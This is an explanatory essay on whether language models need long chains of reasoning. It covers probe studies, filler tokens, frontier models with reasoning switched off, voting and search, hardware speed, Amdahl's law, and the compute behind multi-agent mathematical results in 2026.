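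But even on problems labelled as having one step, the chain added more than 40 points on both benchmarks. Either the labels miss many steps or the chain helps in some other way, for example by letting the model work out what it needs to find before it calculates. Problems with more steps also tend to be harder in other ways. The theorem behind the study, by Lijie Chen and colleagues, can't resolve this, because for these models it guarantees failure only on prompts whose token count has more than 10<sup>34</sup> digits.

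GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models could also have memorized answers, which would distort the scores. To check, Kurtulush used GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. The gain from a chain stayed between 59 and 66 points for all three models. However, the largest model's direct score fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so it may have memorized some of the original answers. Generating new numbers for every question avoids this problem.

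### How early a model settles on its answer

If a model's answer is already fixed when it starts writing, its chain may be unnecessary. Xu, Yu and colleagues (*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, 2026) looked for signs of this with a probe, a small network trained to predict the final answer from the model's hidden vector at a given point in the chain. They tried it on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the same tasks.

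One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or an even number of times in a series, which the chain goes through one digit at a time. With one digit still to count, the probe's average probability for the right answer was 0.51 for both models, no better than chance. Right after the last digit, it was 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. In another task, deciding whether two points lie on the same closed loop of links, the answer likewise became readable only once the chain had followed a complete path or loop.

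These models evidently did each step when they wrote it, but they may have been able to do it sooner. With one digit left, they needed only one more step, and much smaller transformers can find the parity of a long series in a single pass. A probe can also miss information that a vector holds in a complicated form.

On questions of knowledge and common sense, the probe did much better than chance from the first few tokens. But its early guesses were less accurate than the same model's answers when it responded without a chain of reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret these guesses as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of reasoning done in advance.

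The impression can still show when to skip the chain. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens, then made it answer directly if the probe was already confident. The model skipped the chain on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU and none of the parity problems. Across all tasks, accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, but the model skipped only 2.8% of its chains. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so Xu and colleagues had to turn the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions.

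### Filler tokens

Removing the words of a chain doesn't always remove the computation. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, have nothing to do with the problem, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that on certain tasks a model can do as well with them as with a written chain. Commercial models of that time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, didn't benefit from them on common benchmarks.

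Later models do benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt reports that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51% when the model answered directly. Baherwani and colleagues then used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler and tested models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. The table shows results for six of their 13 models.

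| Model | Arithmetic, direct | With filler | Multiplication, direct | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

As He and colleagues point out, filler gives a pass more width but no more depth, because its content is fixed in advance and can't carry a result from one pass to the next. If filler improves a direct answer, it's probably because part of the calculation can run in parallel at the extra positions. *Reading Between the Dots* reports direct evidence of this in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On three kinds of task, the researchers recovered intermediate values from the hidden vectors with 80% to 95% accuracy.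 When they copied a model's stored results at the filler positions from one question to another, the answers changed accordingly.

Filler can also help for other reasons. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, and in one setting the filler still helped with multiplication. Those positions can't have been processing the question, so they may only have changed how the model spread its attention. The effect also depended on the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered this model's accuracy when the prompt had no examples and raised it when there were ten. In another model, Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours cut multiplication accuracy to almost zero, because the model dropped the short answer format and wrote at length.

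It therefore makes sense to test direct answers with and without filler, and to count the replies that broke the format. The gains from filler are small compared with those from a real chain on the same problems.

### Frontier models with reasoning switched off

The testing firm Artificial Analysis also scores some of the strongest models with their reasoning switched off. Its *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* gives OpenAI's model, released in September 2026, 45 on an index that combines ten tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model 53 at maximum effort that month, probably on the same version of the index. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60 without reasoning and 70 with it on the late-2025 version of the index. Both models kept about 85% of their score without reasoning.

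Turning reasoning off removes the separate stretch of reasoning before the answer, but it leaves the model many passes that build on one another. GPT-6 Astra still wrote 12 million tokens during the tests with reasoning off. In several of the tests, the model uses software tools over many turns and can read the result of one action before it chooses the next. The results therefore don't show that these models need their chains for only 15% of their performance.

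A long visible answer can serve as a chain of reasoning too. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students. With reasoning off, it scored 39.4%, rising to 60.6% when it was asked to write its steps in the answer. These percentages are consistent with 13 and 20 correct answers out of 33, and with so few problems the size of the gain would be uncertain.

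Outsiders also can't see everything a closed model does before it answers. Baherwani and colleagues measured direct accuracy on nested arithmetic of 23.2% for GPT-5.2 and 99.8% for GPT-5.5. They had no control over how the provider ran the model, so GPT-5.5 may have done some hidden reasoning, or it may have learnt a much better way to do such sums in one pass. The delay before the answer can help to tell which. On Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, the wait for the first token of the answer rises from about 3 seconds at low effort to 200 seconds at maximum effort. If GPT-5.5 did answer directly, its budget for nested arithmetic is at least seven operations, the most that the test included, and only longer problems could show its limit.

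## Spending compute instead: longer chains, parallel attempts and faster hardware

If a chain of steps can't be removed, developers can still use more compute to make it longer, run many copies of it at once or run each step faster. They can also use compute to train a better model, which may need a shorter chain.

### Longer chains

Current models do better when they reason for longer, but each further gain takes a larger increase in reasoning time. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes nearly seventy times as long to begin its answer as at low effort, and it probably scores less than eight points higher on the Artificial Analysis index.

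A long chain is useful only if the model can still use the earlier steps when it reaches the later ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test made up of puzzle games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly. One setting kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condensed older material to make room for new. Turning on both tripled the score. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol now solved all six.

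Some long chains do worse than short ones. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers that a model gave to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest chain was right, on average, 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more often than a randomly chosen one. Across all the benchmarks, the answer with the longest chain was right 5.4 to 18.8 points less often.

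Harder questions can't explain the longer chains, since the question is the same each time. But a model that has made a mistake probably writes more before it settles on an answer, so the mistake may cause the extra length rather than the reverse. Cutting off an unfinished chain is different, and it lowered accuracy when He and colleagues tried it.

Mistakes also accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will almost never complete 1,000 steps without an error. Suppose it checks every step, catches nine mistakes in ten, never rejects a correct step and redoes the steps it rejects. About one accepted step in a thousand is then wrong, and the chain succeeds about 36% of the time. The checks roughly double the chain's length but make it more than 8,000 times as likely to succeed.

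### Voting and selection

A model can also answer the same question many times. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, describe the two usual ways of choosing among the answers. Majority voting takes the most frequent one, while best-of-*n* uses a checker or a second model to pick the best of the *n* answers.

Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent votes is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

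Best-of-*n* needs only one success, provided the checker can recognise it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. Repeated attempts suit mathematics, where a proof can be very hard to find but a program such as Lean can check it reliably.

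Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts tends to raise the score on a whole benchmark by about the same number of points. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports this finding from Brown and colleagues, but adds that there is no general law yet for compute used to answer a question. Too much depends on the method, the difficulty of the questions and the quality of the checker.

Independent attempts add total work but no serial depth. If a model writes a thousand chains of 500 tokens, each is only 500 passes long, and none can use what another has found. Taking a majority vote on their answers adds hardly any depth, because majority gates can count the votes in a constant number of layers. Mirtaheri and colleagues use this to prove a limit on voting for the task of deciding which of two points in a network is connected to a starting point. If each chain has constant length, voting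 does hardly better than guessing on large networks, even with a polynomial number of chains. The proof assumes that TC0 doesn't contain every problem that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. This assumption would follow from TC0 ≠ NC1.

### One long chain or exponentially many short ones

The same paper gives a sharper comparison for chains of moderate length, using a kind of maze. The model reads a jumbled list of links and must find which of two end points is reachable from the start. Each junction has a short path and a longer path to the next junction, plus a dead end. From the second junction on, the path not taken from the previous junction also leads back to it. The links at a junction don't show which path is which.

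A model that guesses has one chance in three of taking the short path at the first junction and one in four at each later one. For *d* junctions, the chance of following the shortest route all the way is 1/(3 × 4<sup>*d*−1</sup>), or 1 in 768 for five junctions. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on three kinds of chain and counted how often each model wrote a valid route or search to an end point:

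| Chains in the training data | Valid chains, five junctions |
|---|---|
| The shortest route | 0.0% |
| A route found by searching, without the wrong turns | 11.2% |
| The whole search, including wrong turns | 100% |

The first model could not distinguish between the paths and had never learnt to backtrack from a wrong one. A larger token budget made little difference.

If short chains succeed once in 768 attempts, the best-of-*n* formula gives about 2,300 chains for a 95% chance of at least one success. A full search has to list only about 50 points. With ten junctions, the number of short chains needed rises to 2.4 million, while the search grows to about 100 points.

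Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a gap of this kind for methods that start at the beginning of the maze and can only look up the neighbours of points they have already found. In a maze with 200 junctions, no dead ends, and long paths twice the length of the short ones, a search that looks up about 2.5 times as many points as the shortest route contains is right at least 99.8% of the time. With only 1.125 times as many points as that route contains, no such method is right more than 50.01% of the time, and raising that to two-thirds would take over six million votes.

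Three language models with 32 billion weights behaved similarly on a maze with two junctions. They did no better than guessing without a chain of reasoning, and they needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting helped only once the chains were that long.

A model can learn to write the longer chain by itself. On mazes with three junctions, the researchers repeatedly trained the second model in the table on its own successful chains. After four rounds, its share of valid chains had risen from 21% to 92%, and the chains had become longer.

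The exponential gap depends on the assumption that a model can look only a link or so ahead. The researchers support this with experiments and earlier work on transformers, but they have not proved it. The doubling method for shortest routes would cross a maze of 200 links in eight rounds, so the problem itself is not inherently serial.

### Clock speed and speed of thought

Faster hardware makes each step take less time but doesn't reduce the number of steps. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, explains why AI does not think ten million times as fast as a person. People sometimes infer that figure because a graphics processor runs at about a billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second.

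A single clock tick is much too short for a useful piece of work. Nvidia's A100 chip runs at 1.41 billion ticks a second, but even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, because of delays in fetching data and starting each operation. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of these in series for each token, so each token takes at least 20 milliseconds and the model can produce at most 50 tokens a second. The chip can work on many other requests at the same time, but this doesn't speed up any single chain.

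Graphics processors have slower clocks than ordinary processors, at 1 to 2 billion ticks a second against 3 to 5 billion, according to Mississippi State University's *Parallel Computing Theory*. They run AI models faster because they have thousands of simple units working at the same time. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, mainly because faster chips would have been too hot to cool, and most of the growth since then has been in the number of units.

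A run from September 2026 suggests that 50 tokens a second is still about right for ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of a model, working as agents, wrote roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 41 tokens a second each, including any time spent waiting for tools. Specialised chips can be much faster. Cerebras chips keep a model's weights next to the arithmetic units, which reduces the time spent fetching them, and have run large open models at around a thousand tokens a second. At that speed, a chain of 20,000 tokens takes 20 seconds, compared with nearly seven minutes at 50 tokens a second.

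At 50 tokens a second, a 100-layer model runs through 5,000 layers in series every second. A brain can fit 100 to 200 neural responses in a row into the same time. By this count, the model takes 25 to 50 times as many serial steps as the brain, rather than ten million times as many, though the comparison is rough because a layer and a neuron do different work.

### Training compute against search

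*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of a search. The search examines positions one after another, using what it has found so far to choose the next.

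Jones let networks from different stages of training examine between 1 and 512 positions for each move on a 9-by-9 board. For the same playing strength, ten times as much compute in training replaced about fifteen times as much during play, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, replacing a search of 512 positions takes about 200 times as much training compute, if the network stays the same size.

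This exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected compute to help much more during play than during training. A search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. Each increase in board size, for example from 8-by-8 to 9-by-9, multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones's best networks played almost perfectly on the 9-by-9 board, so search could add little, though in chess it still helps even the strongest networks.

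Researchers have studied how to divide a compute budget between training a language model and using it. The standard recipe, Chinchilla (2022), balances the size of a model against the amount of training text, but leaves out the compute needed to run the model. A 2023 extension included that compute for questions answered in a single attempt. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also counts repeated attempts, and finds that it is then best to "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla recommends. Each attempt takes less compute with a smaller model, so the same budget covers more attempts, whereas in Hex extra training reduced the amount of search.

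### When 95% of a chain disappears

Amdahl's law gives the saving from speeding up only part of a task:

speed-up = 1 / (*S* + *P*/*N*)

*S* is the share of the original time that is not sped up, *P* = 1 − *S* is the rest, and *N* is how many times faster the rest becomes. Mississippi State University presents the formula as a rule about adding processors, but it applies equally to a partly collapsed chain of reasoning.

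Suppose a chain has 10,000 equal steps and a better method replaces 9,500 of them with one. The chain now has 501 steps and runs 19.96 times as fast. Even if the 9,500 steps took no time, the other 500 would limit the speed-up to 20. A speed-up of 100 would require removing 99% of the chain.

OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their proof, and another model took 17 more to write it in Lean and verify it. If the agents had found the proof instantly, the whole job would have taken 17 hours instead of 105, about six times as fast. The formula uses shares of time, so an agent that spends half its time waiting for programs to run can become at most twice as fast, however few steps its reasoning takes.

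Extra processors can still be worthwhile because people can use them for larger problems. If 5% of a job is serial, 100 processors finish it only about 17 times as fast as one. But if the parallel part grows with the number of processors and the serial part does not, the 100 processors do about 95 times as much work in the original time. This second rule is due to John Gustafson and Edwin Barsis.

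### A rare question and a frequent one

How often a kind of question comes up largely determines whether training a model to answer it directly, without a chain of thought, saves money. Suppose tokens cost $10 per million, a chain of thought takes 20,000 tokens and a direct answer takes 20. A chain then costs 20 cents and a direct answer costs 0.02 cents. Suppose also that training the model to answer directly takes 100,000 worked examples, which cost $20,000 to produce, and another $5,000 for the training itself. These prices are invented, but the comparison works the same way with real ones.

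| | 1,000 questions a year | 1 million questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Chains, first year | $200 | $73 million |
| Training and direct answers, first year | $25,000 | $98,000 |
| Time to recover the cost of training | 125 years | 3 hours |

The table assumes that direct answers are just as accurate. If they are wrong five percentage points more often and each extra mistake costs $5, the extra mistakes cost 25 cents per question on average. That is more than the chain costs, so keeping the chain is better even for the frequent question.

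If the same question keeps coming up in the same form, a developer can simply store the answer. Proofs are an extreme case, since a theorem needs proving only once. Training a model to prove that particular theorem in one step would have no later use, so a developer has to spend compute on the search or train a model that is better at mathematics in general.

### The runs behind the mathematics of 2026

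AI developers have published some figures about the runs that produced their mathematical results:

| Result | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros of the zeta function on the critical line (Anthropic) | about 60 | a day and a half, after an earlier session |
| Breakdown of the Euler equations (OpenAI) | nearly 100 | about 50 hours |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | about 10,000 | 88 hours |
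| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | not disclosed | 6 October to 16 November |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's system proved that they can break down, because the speed of a fluid that starts at rest can grow without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

The 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof measure total work. A single agent writing 41 tokens a second would need a century to produce them. The run lasted 88 hours, so at that speed its longest chain could contain at most 13 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the total. Even at a thousand tokens a second, the longest possible chain would be only about a quarter of 1% of the total.

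However, the agents communicated with each other rather than making independent attempts. They sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens. OpenAI gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and later collected the most useful ideas from each group and used them to guide the others. The run was therefore a chain of results with much parallel work at each stage.

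The compute needed for a new result varies widely. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The tokens needed to find all the solutions in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices. Parallel compute also suits separate problems, which can be worked on at the same time. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

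Some long searches lead to short arguments. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a research version of Claude, asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, had instead improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of the zeta function lie where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 subagents in a second session, using 31 million tokens in all. The key step was an inequality that combined ideas from existing papers. A model that was better at choosing which ideas to try might have found it with far fewer tokens.

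Other runs waste very little. Anthropic also had Claude write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, following a published version of Andrew Wiles's argument. Dozens of agents took 11 days and proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The agents used earlier theorems to prove harder ones, so many of the steps depended on one another. But the number of theorems again measures total work, and the run shows what it takes to write out a known argument, not to find a new one.

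Less is known about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes a series of ideas, each suggesting the next. Two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting led to a similar but more general one, where Claude took over much of the work. The letter's timeline runs from a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October to 16 November. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power the work took. At ten tokens a line, the 17 million lines of the first version come to 170 million tokens. One agent writing 50 tokens a second would need 39 days just to write them out, so many agents probably wrote parts of it at the same time.

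These results show that long runs with many agents can solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but not that the chains had to be so long. To test that, someone would have to give the same model the same problem and the same total number of tokens, but limit the length of each chain and stop the agents from reading one another's results. OpenAI's run doesn't test this, because the company changed the prompts, the number of agents and the model during it.
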